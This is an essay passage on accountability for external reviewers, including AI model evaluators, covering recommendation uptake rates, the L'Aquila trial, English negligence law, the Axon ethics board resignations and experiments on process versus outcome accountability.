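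Judging reviewers by uptake also gives them a reason to follow up on their recommendations. Otherwise, a reviewer might publish a report, get some press coverage and move on to the next subject. GAO updates the status of its recommendations at least once a year. In fiscal 2025 it sent 31 letters to the heads of departments and agencies, and for the first time it also wrote to chief financial officers and chief information officers at some of them. Some of this work would probably happen without a target, but the target gives managers a reason to fund it.

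### The case against

Reviewers can raise their own uptake rate because they choose what to recommend. If the hospital's reviewer had left out the night nurses and the other two major problems, the rate would have been seven out of seven, or 100 per cent. If the reviewer had kept the major recommendations but split each minor one in two, it would have been 14 out of 17, or 82 per cent. Neither change would have made patients safer, and with the first, nobody would have told the hospital that it needed more nurses.

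A reviewer judged by the share of its recommendations that are accepted also scores worse for making an unwelcome one, especially when the decision-maker is determined to refuse it. David Nutt's council had 95 per cent of its recommendations on cannabis accepted, and could have reached 100 per cent by saying nothing about the drug's classification.

A single recommendation can also be worth a great deal. FedManager cites an open recommendation that Congress equalise what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays for certain services in different settings. GAO thinks this could save $157 billion over ten years. It would be perverse for GAO to drop the subject because Congress had not acted, yet doing so would raise its unweighted implementation rate.

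Finally, the decision-maker controls the uptake rate. GAO sets a target for the rate at which agencies implement its recommendations, but it lists the speed of implementation among the factors beyond its control. In the two-week case, the developer declined the reviewer's only recommendation, so the reviewer's uptake rate was zero. The developer could have raised it to 100 per cent by changing its mind, without the reviewer doing anything.

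The objections to measuring uptake seem to outweigh the case for it when somebody uses the rate to decide a reviewer's pay, contract or reappointment, but they are weaker when the reviewer uses it to find stalled recommendations. A developer that chose its evaluators by their uptake rates would favor reviewers who recommend things it was willing to do.

### Whether reviewers have made easier requests

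It is harder to show that reviewers actually soften their recommendations to improve their rates. GAO (2026) reports 1,173 new recommendations in fiscal 2026, down 36 per cent from 1,833 the year before. The number of reports and other products fell only from 671 to 663, so the average number of recommendations per product fell from about 2.7 to about 1.8.

GAO might have become more selective after missing its target, or it might equally have examined different subjects, been asked by Congress for more descriptive work, or merged recommendations it once would have listed separately. The total doesn't show whether the recommendations GAO didn't make would have been hard or easy to implement. Under the five-year rule, recommendations from fiscal 2026 will not affect the rate until 2031, and some of the managers who approved them will have left by then. That delay must weaken the temptation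 to make recommendations easy to implement.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. GAO kept pressing NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs on priority recommendations that they had done little to implement, and added new ones. GAO also accepts that some reports should contain no recommendations. Its target is for 60 per cent of new products to include at least one, and 62 per cent did in fiscal 2025. A much higher target would give staff a reason to add trivial recommendations to every report.

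When GAO had trouble reaching 80 per cent, its clearest change was to the deadline. It made this change openly, with a decent justification, and without having to ask agencies for less. Even so, an organisation under pressure to meet a target can change the measure as well as the work.

Sometimes the decision-maker directly limits what reviewers can request, as OpenAI did with its time limit in the gpt-oss review. That limit probably raised the share of recommendations OpenAI could adopt, but there is no sign that METR wanted a higher adoption rate.

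A proper test would need independent experts to grade the difficulty and importance of recommendations from before and after a reviewer adopted an uptake target, without knowing which ones the recipients had accepted. If the later recommendations were easier but no less important, the reviewer might have learned to write better ones. If they were both easier and less important, the critics would have a strong case. An uptake target clearly gives reviewers an incentive to ask for less, but without such a test we don't know how much it changes what they recommend.

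### What a high or low rate can show

A high uptake rate is decent evidence that a reviewer writes usable recommendations. It also suggests that the decision-maker is willing to cooperate, at least on the matters raised. It is poor evidence that the reviewer found the most important problems, because the rate excludes recommendations that a timid reviewer never made.

A low acceptance rate may mean that the reviewer was vague, impractical or wrong, or that the reviewer was right about something the decision-maker didn't want to hear. The reasons given for refusal are the best guide to which explanation is correct. If a hospital replies that it already employs the nurses the reviewer asked for, and its records confirm this, the reviewer made a mistake. If it replies that nurses are expensive, the recommendation may still be sound. When nobody replies, as with many coroners' reports, it is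 even harder to judge the advice from the rate.

Comparisons are more useful than a single percentage. GAO uses the same definition for NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, so the gap between 72 and 88 per cent probably reflects differences between the agencies, or in what GAO asked of each, more than GAO's general competence. Likewise, if one AI developer refused most recommendations from three unrelated reviewers while its competitors accepted similar ones, the developer would have more to explain than the reviewers would.

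When there are only a handful of recommendations, listing them is better than calculating a rate. If readers can see that the hospital corrected its forms but hired no nurses, they do not need to choose between rates of 70 and 32 per cent.

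## Whether reviewers should answer for outcomes

Reviewers have some influence over whether anyone carries out their recommendations, but less over what happens afterwards. Many advisers think they should not have to answer for the outcomes. *Following the science*, an interview study of scientists who advised governments in five European countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that most saw their job as giving evidence and recommendations, and saw decisions as the government's responsibility. *There Is No One Truth* quotes a German adviser as saying, "I also don't have to take responsibility for what I advise, like a politician."

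The argument for this view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People answer only for what they control.
2. A decision-maker who is free to decline a recommendation controls the outcome.
3. Therefore, the reviewer does not answer for the outcome.

The conclusion follows only if the second premise means that the decision-maker alone controls the outcome. If the reviewer controls part of it, the reviewer might have to answer for that part.

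In "Ascribing Responsibility to Advisers in Government" (1983; reprinted as *The Responsibility of Advisers*, Thompson, 2004), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson criticises three claims that people make to excuse advisers. They are, roughly, that the adviser did not cause the result, did not intend it, or was only there to advise. Thompson objects that each claim makes one feature of the adviser's position the only test of responsibility, though each may contribute to a full account once substantially modified.

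### Whether people answer only for what they control

Adams (2014) gives good counterexamples to the first premise in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*. Parents are responsible for seeing that their young children eat, not just for trying to feed them. A ship's captain is responsible for getting the passengers safely to their destination. Nobody controls famines or storms, yet a captain whose ship sinks in a storm has still failed to do what the job required, even if nobody could fairly blame the captain.

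These examples fit the developer better than the reviewer. A captain commands the ship and has agreed to bring it home, while a reviewer is more like a surveyor who inspects the hull and reports to the captain. If Adams is right that some roles include responsibility for outcomes, we still have to ask which outcomes the reviewer is responsible for.

A weaker version of the first premise, that it is unfair to blame people for something they could not have affected, is more plausible and doesn't require full control. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds a person responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Being one cause among several can be enough. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so a reviewer who never opened a folder of test results could not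 plead ignorance of what was in it.

### Whether the decision-maker alone controls the outcome

Under Thompson's usual test, a person's action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose the reviewer in the two-week case had told the executives that the testing was adequate, and suppose the executives would have delayed the release if they had known about the gap. The reviewer's report and the executives' decision would both be causes of any harm that followed. The report would have influenced the executives even though they were free to ignore it.

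The reviewer might reply that the developer would have found a more lenient reviewer anyway. Thompson rejects this kind of excuse because, if it works for one person, it works for everyone who could have taken that person's place, and then nobody is responsible. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, goes further, arguing that someone can be an accomplice to a crime without causally contributing to it, since help only needs the potential to contribute. Releasing a model is not usually a crime, but similar reasoning applies to a reviewer who knowingly writes a misleading report to help justify a release that would have happened anyway.

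Lawyers sometimes say that a later free choice breaks the chain between an earlier act and the harm. According to Wikisum's *Moral responsibility of public officials*, a set of unsigned student notes on a 1980 article by Thompson, Thompson accepted that this could excuse a political adviser, depending on how much influence the adviser had. The notes carry a disclaimer about their accuracy, but the position fits his later work.

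Some reviewers have much more influence than others. *Science and policy in extremis* describes how British government advisers in March 2020 in effect endorsed closing schools, which the government did on 20 March. A minister in an emergency, with little time and no other source of expertise, may be formally free to refuse such advice but unable to in practice. AI developers usually have their own experts and can more easily disagree with a reviewer.

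Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, makes the stronger claim that a person can be fully, though not necessarily solely, to blame for someone else's free action if she intentionally created the conditions that caused it. This would cover a reviewer who hid a fault so that the developer would go ahead, but not one who honestly missed it.

The second premise is therefore weakest when the decision-maker relies on bad advice. It is strongest when the decision-maker understands good advice and rejects it, because the release would have happened the same way without the report.

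### Sound and unsound advice, followed and declined

Advice is sound if the evidence available at the time supports it, whatever happens later. Decision-makers can follow or decline both sound and unsound advice, which gives four cases.

| Advice | Followed | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The reviewer answers for its reasons and for costs it should have foreseen | The reviewer answers for whether the advice was clear, timely and sent to somebody who could act |
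| Unsound | The reviewer shares responsibility for harm that its error led to | The reviewer answers for the error, even though it did no harm |

Following sound advice can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose the developer delays for two weeks, as the reviewer advised, and in that time attackers exploit a security flaw in its older model. The reviewer should explain why it thought the delay worthwhile, but it could not weigh a flaw that nobody had told it about. The executives knew about the flaw and chose to delay anyway.

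If a reviewer gives sound advice and it is declined, the reviewer answers for very little of the harm, but it still has to answer for how it made its case. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's work, Dobel (1988) notes that Thompson defends the common intuition that people who fight a policy are less responsible for it than people who push it. Thompson also thinks that people who know of a harm but lack the power to stop it should try to persuade others.

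Reviewers sometimes try to persuade by being vague. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have destroyed its credibility. Many of its recommendations were ignored or watered down anyway. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, objects that avoiding blame weakened the recommendations, because readers could not tell who had failed to share information or which jobs needed to change.

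A clear warning also makes it harder for the decision-maker to use ignorance as an excuse, morally as well as in court. *Moral responsibility, culpable ignorance and suppressed disagreement* argues that anyone who hears disagreement must pay attention to it or risk blame for their own ignorance.

A forum that judges reviewers only by outcomes would miss unsound advice that was declined. Suppose the reviewer overlooked the developer's long-task results when it recommended a delay, and the executives declined because they had read those results. Nothing bad happens, so nobody is likely to investigate. But the reviewer worked carelessly and may do so again for a developer that trusts it.

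When people follow a reviewer's unsound advice, false alarms waste time and money, but false reassurance is usually more dangerous because it leads them to drop precautions. False reassurance is also less likely to be challenged, since executives with a release date have much more reason to check an alarming report than a comforting one.

If a reviewer writes that the testing has no serious gaps without checking what the tests covered, and the executives rely on this, the reviewer should share responsibility for the customer's lost records. The executives' share depends on what they knew, and would be large if they already knew that nobody had run a long task. A reviewer who did careful work and missed something that no competent colleague would have found owes an explanation and perhaps a correction, but doesn't deserve blame.

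Thompson recommends describing outcomes precisely before deciding who is responsible for them. It may be impossible to say who caused "the environmental harm" from an oil spill, but it is easier to say who failed to take the usual precautions at the well. Of a review's outcomes, the reviewer has the most control over what the executives knew and understood when they made their decision, and can fairly answer for that in all four cases.

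### How little one outcome reveals

Forums still want to use outcomes to judge whether advice was sound. Suppose two reviewers examine the model in the two-week case. One estimates a 10 per cent risk of a serious incident in its first year, and the other estimates 1 per cent. The developer releases the model, and no serious incident occurs in that year.

A quiet year seems to support the second reviewer, but only barely. The chance of a quiet year was 90 per cent if the first reviewer was right and 99 per cent if the second was. A forum that began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now favour the second by odds of 1.1 to 1 (0.99 divided by 0.90), raising its confidence in the second reviewer from 50 to about 52 per cent.

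Repeated results are more informative. After 20 independent quiet releases with the same two estimates, the odds are 1.1 to the power of 20, or about 6.7 to 1, in favour of the second reviewer. That is fairly strong evidence but not proof, because even with a 10 per cent risk each time, the chance of 20 quiet releases in a row would be about 12 per cent.

The forum learns much more from an incident than from a quiet year, because the first reviewer thought an incident ten times as likely as the second did. One incident would move even odds to 10 to 1 in the first reviewer's favor. If it came after the 20 quiet releases, it would outweigh them and leave that reviewer ahead by about 1.5 to 1.

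The calculation assumes that the results are independent. Twenty slightly different versions of one model, all tested in the same way, may share a hidden flaw and would count for much less than 20 separate cases. The cause of an incident also matters. Harm caused by the model during a five-minute task would support the first reviewer's number but not that reviewer's concern about long tasks.

### Scoring forecasts over many cases

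A forum can judge reviewers more fairly by scoring their forecasts over many cases. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for an incident, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 if there is no incident and 0.81 if there is one.

Suppose both reviewers give their usual estimates for 100 releases and 10 of them go wrong. The first reviewer's average score is 0.090 and the second's is 0.098. If only one release goes wrong, the first averages 0.018 and the second does better with 0.010. These gaps are small, so a forum would need many cases to reliably tell the reviewers apart.

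The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true risk is *p* and the reviewer forecasts *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The reviewer cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating a risk to get attention, or understating it to please a client, therefore makes the expected score worse. A reviewer who writes only "further testing may be beneficial" avoids being scored, which is a good reason to ask for numbers.

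Scoring forecasts against outcomes is seriously misleading when people act on the forecasts, because the score doesn't count the incidents that were avoided as a result. Suppose a reviewer correctly warns that each of 100 releases has a 10 per cent chance of causing an incident. Developers act on 50 of the warnings and remove the danger. About five of the other 50 releases cause incidents. Anyone who counts five incidents in 100 warnings will think the reviewer's estimate was twice the true risk.

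Counting only the 50 refusals would correct this if those cases resembled the rest, but they may not. Developers probably act on the warnings they find most convincing, so the releases that go ahead may be the safer ones, and the reviewer will still look alarmist. Reviewers could partly fix this by making conditional forecasts, such as a 10 per cent risk if the developer releases now and 3 per cent if it tests for two more weeks. The forum would then score only the forecast whose condition came true.

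Carrying out some recommendations produces evidence of whether they were right. If the developer runs the extra tests a reviewer recommended and the model starts deleting files in the sixth hour, the reviewer was right to ask for them, and this is clear without waiting for an accident.

### The L'Aquila trial

In early 2009 a series of small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. On 31 March, members of the Major Risks Commission, a panel of experts, met to discuss the danger. Within a week a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior official in the Civil Protection Department, with manslaughter.

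Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) explains that the experts were charged with failing to warn residents adequately, though people often describe the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake, as does the title of Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* (2014). According to *Italian court acquits six convicted seismologists*, the trial judge, Marco Billi, thought the experts had assessed the risk superficially and wrongly reassured people that they would be safe at home.

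Billi convicted all seven in October 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He gave 943 pages of reasons, which Physics World describes, and criticised their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso. Rosen (2014) reports that a wiretap implicated Bertolaso in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public.

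The defence disputed both the alleged negligence and the link to the deaths. Many witnesses said their relatives had stayed indoors because they believed the small tremors were discharging energy and so making a large earthquake less likely, an idea many scientists think is wrong. According to *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, the defence lawyers said that only De Bernardinis had expressed this idea publicly, in an interview he gave before the meeting, and argued that the commission could not have endorsed it. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the lawyers also disputed whether anyone had proved a clear causal link.

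In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. In their written explanation, the judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, 2015). A year later Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the acquittals and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Cartlidge, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*, 2015). *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from INGV, the geophysics institute that one of the defendants had led, says the courts found that the six had committed no crime.

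De Bernardinis's conviction counts against the second premise. Residents were free to sleep outdoors, but the courts still held him responsible for what his reassurance led some of them to do. The courts acquitted six particular people of one charge, which does not show that advisers can never be responsible for outcomes. But they did refuse to hold everyone at the meeting responsible for what one official had told the press.

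After the appeal, the American Geophysical Union said that scientists must be able to make good-faith efforts to present their research without fear of prosecution. The concern is reasonable, because an expert who risks prison for reassuring people may warn them about everything or refuse to advise. But even a reviewer that acted in good faith should speak up publicly if it knows that an official is using its name to spread a comforting mistake.

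Luck also affected the case. If the tremors had died away, as such tremors usually do, the meeting and the interview would have been the same, but probably nobody would have prosecuted De Bernardinis.

### English law and the purpose of advice

In English law, a professional's liability for negligent advice depends partly on what the advice was for, which is a useful way to divide responsibility. The older leading case, *SAAMCO*, concerned valuers who had negligently overvalued property for lenders before the market fell. In his judgment, Lord Hoffmann imagined a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor carelessly says it is fit, and the mountaineer goes on an expedition. If he is hurt in a way that has nothing to do with his knee, the doctor is not liable, even though the mountaineer would have cancelled the trip if the doctor had been careful.

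Suppose a valuer values a building at £10 million when it is worth £8 million. The borrower defaults, the market falls, and the lender loses £5 million. If the building had been worth £10 million, the lender would still have lost £3 million. The valuer therefore owes £2 million, and the lender bears the rest, because the valuer never promised that the market wouldn't fall.

After *SAAMCO*, lawyers separated "advice" cases from "information" cases. According to New Law Journal, a professional was responsible for all the foreseeable consequences of the transaction in an advice case, but only for the consequences of the information being wrong in an information case. A reviewer's report would have been hard to classify because it contains both findings and recommendations.

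The UK Supreme Court replaced this approach in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). From 2006 the society's auditors, Grant Thornton, negligently told it that it could use hedge accounting, which hid swings in its capital. The society relied on this advice when it bought long-term interest rate swaps to protect its mortgage business. Grant Thornton discovered its mistake in 2013. The society then had too little capital to satisfy its regulator and paid over £32 million to close the swaps early.

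The lower courts had held that the auditors were not liable for this cost, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It asked what risk the advice was supposed to guard against and whether the loss came from that risk. The society had wanted to know whether its business model would work within the rules on capital, and it lost money because the model did not. The old distinction between advice and information is no longer a rigid rule. Asking what would have happened if the advice had been correct is now only a way to check the answer.

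The court also halved the damages because the society had been overly ambitious in matching swaps to mortgages. New Law Journal's *Auditor sued for hedge accounting losses* (2021) puts the sum owed at £13.4 million. A client that was free to decide and decided badly can therefore still recover some of its loss from the adviser.

Suppose the developer in the two-week case had asked only whether its short tests were sound, and the reviewer carelessly said yes. If the model then failed after six hours, the harm would probably fall outside the purpose of the advice, like an avalanche that injures the mountaineer. The harm would fall within that purpose if the developer had asked whether customers could safely leave the model unattended overnight. A reviewer can reduce its responsibility by agreeing to a narrow question, so it should tell readers how narrow the question was.

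These cases concern what an adviser owes its client. A developer could hardly claim to have relied on advice it rejected, and an injured customer who never hired the reviewer might struggle to show that the reviewer owed them a duty. Legal liability therefore doesn't cover everything a reviewer should answer for, but the question about purpose is useful outside court too.

### What a reviewer owes after a refusal

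In the introduction to *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson complains that ethics has neglected what people should do when others fail to do what they ought to. When a developer declines a reviewer's advice, the reviewer can repeat it, take it to someone more senior, publish it or resign.

Before taking drastic action, the reviewer should find out whether the decision-maker understood the advice. *No! Minister*, a guide for British civil servants, tells officials who think a minister is making a serious mistake to check that the minister has the facts, the arguments and a clear recommendation in writing, and has read and understood them. A reviewer could do the same with a short letter. After that, repeating the advice is useful only if the reviewer has new evidence or the decision-maker has misread the old evidence.

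A reviewer may not need to do anything more if the executives give a reason for declining its recommendation. If they reply that the new model fixes a security flaw in the old one, the reviewer has done its job, even if it would still prefer a delay. It has more reason to go to the company's board or a regulator when the danger is severe, when the people at risk don't know about it, or when the executives ignore its finding. Publishing the finding is the natural next step if those people could protect themselves, for instance by not leaving the model unattended. The reviewer's contract may forbid publication, so it has reason to settle the right to publish before starting work.

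Resignation is the hardest choice to judge. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board of outside experts on technology, policing and privacy. In June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers. It planned to station them in schools and other likely targets, surrounded by cameras with live video, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The board had pleaded with Axon to pull back before the announcement, and nine of its 12 members resigned within a week after it.

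The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes the resigning members' statement, in which they said they had joined "understanding that we are advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They had accepted those refusals. This time, the members said, Axon had broken its commitment to consult them (Policing Project, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*, 2022). Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board.

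An adviser who resigns whenever the company declines their advice is demanding a veto. But if the company stops consulting its advisers on the decisions that matter most, it is sensible for them to resign, because leaving their names on its website would give the public a false impression of independent scrutiny.

Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes Smith calling it "unfortunate" that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. He had earlier said he wanted to make the idea part of a public conversation about school safety. Friedman replied that Axon would not have had a product for a couple of years, so there was no need to rush past the board.

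Axon halted the project, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports, so the resignations may have achieved what months of advice had not. Public criticism of the announcement could also have stopped the project without them. The gain may not have lasted, because The Markup reports that Axon later bought a military drone maker. By then the nine who resigned were no longer on the board to question the purchase. A reviewer can resign only once, and those most willing to do so are often the ones whose criticism the company most needs.

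### The case for binding powers

If reviewers cannot fairly answer for outcomes they do not control, one response is to give them more control. Thompson argues that those required to answer for an outcome should be those who contributed to it. On this view, if the public wants reviewers to answer for dangerous releases, it should let reviewers block them. A veto would also spare reviewers the choice between staying quiet and resigning. It would matter most where a developer profits from a release and other people bear the risk.

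Reviewers with more power would need more scrutiny. Durrant makes this point in *Special advisers with greater powers also require greater scrutiny*, about political advisers in Downing Street who took on new responsibilities. A reviewer with a veto would have to answer for the harm it let through and for the harm its delays caused. If it were blamed for incidents but not for delays, it would tend to block too much. It would therefore need the information and staff to weigh both dangers, and would then be doing much of the executives' job.

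The main objection to binding powers is that they let decision-makers shift the blame. The executives could say the reviewer had approved the model, and the reviewer could say it had relied on the executives' data. ConservativeHome's *Sunak and sentencing* (2023) complains that British governments have handed so many functions to regulators and other semi-independent bodies that the line of accountability to ministers has blurred. The New European's *The new doctrine of ministerial irresponsibility* describes how, after a fiasco over school exam results, the head of the exams regulator stepped down and the prime minister decided to remove the education department's top official, while the minister stayed.

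Both articles are opinion pieces, and the second also weakens the objection. It mentions an inquiry that partly blamed an immigration scandal on the people who had briefed the Home Secretary. Those people had no veto, so denying advisers binding powers does not protect them from becoming scapegoats. A written record of what the reviewer advised and what the decision-maker did would protect them better.

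A reviewer's power can also fall between advice and a full veto. *There Is No One Truth* describes a committee in Thuringia that made policy-makers justify some departures from its advice. A reviewer could be allowed to pause a release for two weeks but not cancel it, or the company could need its board's signature to override a serious warning. The signature would make it harder to shift blame than a veto would, because the directors would have put their names to the decision.

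A full veto makes most sense for a narrow question with a published standard, such as whether a developer has completed the tests it promised. The reviewer can answer that question from the records, and outsiders can check the answer. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also requires judging how much risk to accept and who should bear it. A reviewer who makes that decision has become a regulator, so the public should be able to appoint and dismiss them.

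## Experiments on judging people by process or by outcome

Whether judging reviewers by outcomes is fair is a separate question from whether it improves their work. Psychologists have run experiments on accountability for more than four decades, usually with volunteers rather than institutional reviewers.

In a typical experiment, participants make a series of estimates or choices. The experimenter tells a "process group" in advance that it will have to explain how it decided, in writing or in an interview, and tells an "outcome group" that only results will count. Researchers then compare the quality of the two groups' judgements. Some experiments add a group that is not held accountable. Without this group, if the process group does better, the reason could be either that explaining helps people or that the pressure to get results harms them.

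*Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral thesis from Rotterdam, lists more than a dozen comparisons of process and outcome accountability, including one by Chang and colleagues on forecasting. Most favour process accountability, but Sluga notes that hardly any independent researchers have repeated them.

### Early results

People who have put money into a failing project often put in more, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of stopping this. The three most effective were judging people by how they decided, making a bad result less threatening, and setting a minimum target that, if missed, would trigger a change of policy.

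Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) ran two experiments on probability judgements. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), holding people accountable for their process did not improve overall accuracy in either experiment. In one it improved calibration, meaning that events people called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. In the other it improved discrimination, the ability to tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't. People held accountable for their process also used irrelevant information more often.

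The benefit of judging people by process seems to depend on the task. In three experiments by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, participants learned to estimate a quantity from several clues. The process group did better than the outcome group when each clue simply added to the answer, but not when the importance of one clue depended on another. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, say that the outcome group did better on these complex tasks, but Hoffmann and colleagues report no difference in accuracy.

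For reviewers, checking whether a developer ran each test it promised resembles the simple task, and judging how a model's hacking ability might combine with weak monitoring resembles the complex one.

### When explaining improves thinking

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability. Their review and Tetlock's earlier experiments suggest that having to explain themselves improves people's thinking mainly when they know about it before they see the evidence and don't know what their audience thinks.

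The timing of accountability matters because people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. In one of Tetlock's experiments, accountability stopped people from giving too much weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they knew before they started that they would have to justify their judgement.

Agreeing with an audience is easier than thinking an issue through, so it matters whether people know the audience's view. When Tetlock asked people for their positions on controversial issues, those who knew the audience's view leaned towards it. Those who didn't know it showed more complex thinking in their private notes, apparently because they were preparing for objections from any side.

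A reviewer can easily meet the first condition, because it can find out before starting who will examine its work. The second is harder to meet. In the two-week case, the reviewer knows that the executives want to release the model on time. An accrediting body that inspected the reviewer's working papers would be a better audience, as long as it had not revealed its own views on the release.

### Failed replications

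The finding about failing projects did not replicate in two later experiments. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) repeated Simonson and Staw's experiment as closely as they could and did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger accountability instruction, and again did not find them. An online replication atlas, in its entry for *Deescalation strategies*, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

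The escalation effect may be less reliable than psychologists once thought. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) describes an attempt to repeat the 1976 study that first demonstrated it. The 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects instead of putting more money into losing ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for the 1976 study. If participants don't escalate in the first place, an experiment cannot show that accountability stops them.

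An earlier study had found that accountability reduced loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. But in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) found no effect of either process or outcome accountability in their first two experiments.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared people who had to justify their judgements with people who didn't. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous bugs in pictures were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Each person made 250 practice judgements and got feedback on every one. One group also had to justify 20 of these judgements well enough for someone else to reproduce them. In a later test, that group's average error was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 50, compared with 5.5 for people who hadn't justified any. The statistical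 evidence favoured there being no real difference between them.

The second experiment, with 110 people, used a simpler rule of the kind that had previously favoured process accountability. The errors were 6.2 and 5.8, and the test results were about 11 times as likely if justification made no difference as if it helped. People who had to justify a judgement were only slightly less confident immediately afterwards.

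Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may have worsened people's judgements in the earlier studies, rather than process accountability improving them. They cannot settle this with their own experiments because they paid every participant for accuracy, which is a mild form of outcome accountability. Twenty justifications in 250 judgements may also be too few to change how people think.

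### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from the forecasting study on Sluga's list. The study followed 1,850 people from August 2014 to June 2015, as part of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. Participants could give probability estimates on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could revise their estimates until each question closed.

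Participants in the main experiment had 90 minutes of training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then judged an outcome group on accuracy, a process group on method, and a combined group equally on both. Half of the process score measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as making frequent forecasts and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful each written explanation was. The process group learned how its questions turned out, but the outcomes did not affect its monthly scores.

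The researchers gave each group's average forecast a Brier score, using the version that counts every possible answer and so runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The outcome group scored 0.28, the combined group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would match the outcome group's score by always giving the correct answer a 63 per cent chance, and the process group's by always giving it 59 per cent. The standardised difference between these two groups was 0.23, which is small by the usual convention.

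For individual forecasters, the difference was less clear. The process group was slightly less accurate than the outcome group on one measure and about the same on another. The outcome group had no real advantage on early questions but did better on later ones, which suggests its members were learning from their results. Individuals in the combined group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

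Forecasters who answered to nobody did much worse, scoring 0.41. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to this group or the main experiment, so accountability may not explain the whole gap.

The process group's explanations were the most persuasive. Forecasters who read them changed their own forecasts 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent for the combined group's explanations and 8.2 per cent for the outcome group's. About 85 per cent of all these changes improved accuracy, and the average improvement was similar whichever group had written the explanation.

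In all three groups, people who reported using the training guidelines more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. Its members may have focused on writing explanations that the raters would like. The study tested only one process score, and a different one might have produced a different result.

### Why the effects might differ

One explanation is that people who expect to explain themselves look at the evidence more carefully. Rotterdam School of Management describes an eye-tracking experiment in which process accountability led to better decisions. An added aid greatly improved the outcome group's decisions but did not help the process group, perhaps because it prompted work that the process group was already doing. However, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how much information their groups gathered.

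Another plausible explanation is that outcome accountability makes people anxious, because they may fail through bad luck. The only study Sluga knew of that had measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

Process accountability can also encourage people to choose whichever method is easiest to defend. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects how people decide, but not always for the better. Patil and colleagues point out that most laboratory studies would miss this problem because their participants did not know which methods the experimenter approved of. Organisations usually have an official method, and an employee who follows it has an excuse if things go wrong.

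Patil and colleagues also suspect that experimenters treated the process groups more kindly. Experimenters often invited these participants to an interview about their thinking, while outcome groups sometimes just received a bonus for good results, so some of the benefit may have come from feeling respected.

Outcome accountability leaves people freer to drop a method that no longer works. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes a 1986 experiment in which participants who had to answer for accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters had given them. Dropping a rule helps only if people replace it with something better. The paper also describes two opposite errors, following rules too closely and straying too far from them.

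### From volunteers to reviewers

Participants in these experiments made their own judgements, usually got quick feedback and had little to lose. A reviewer advises somebody else, may wait years to learn whether the advice was right, and sees only what the decision-maker provides.

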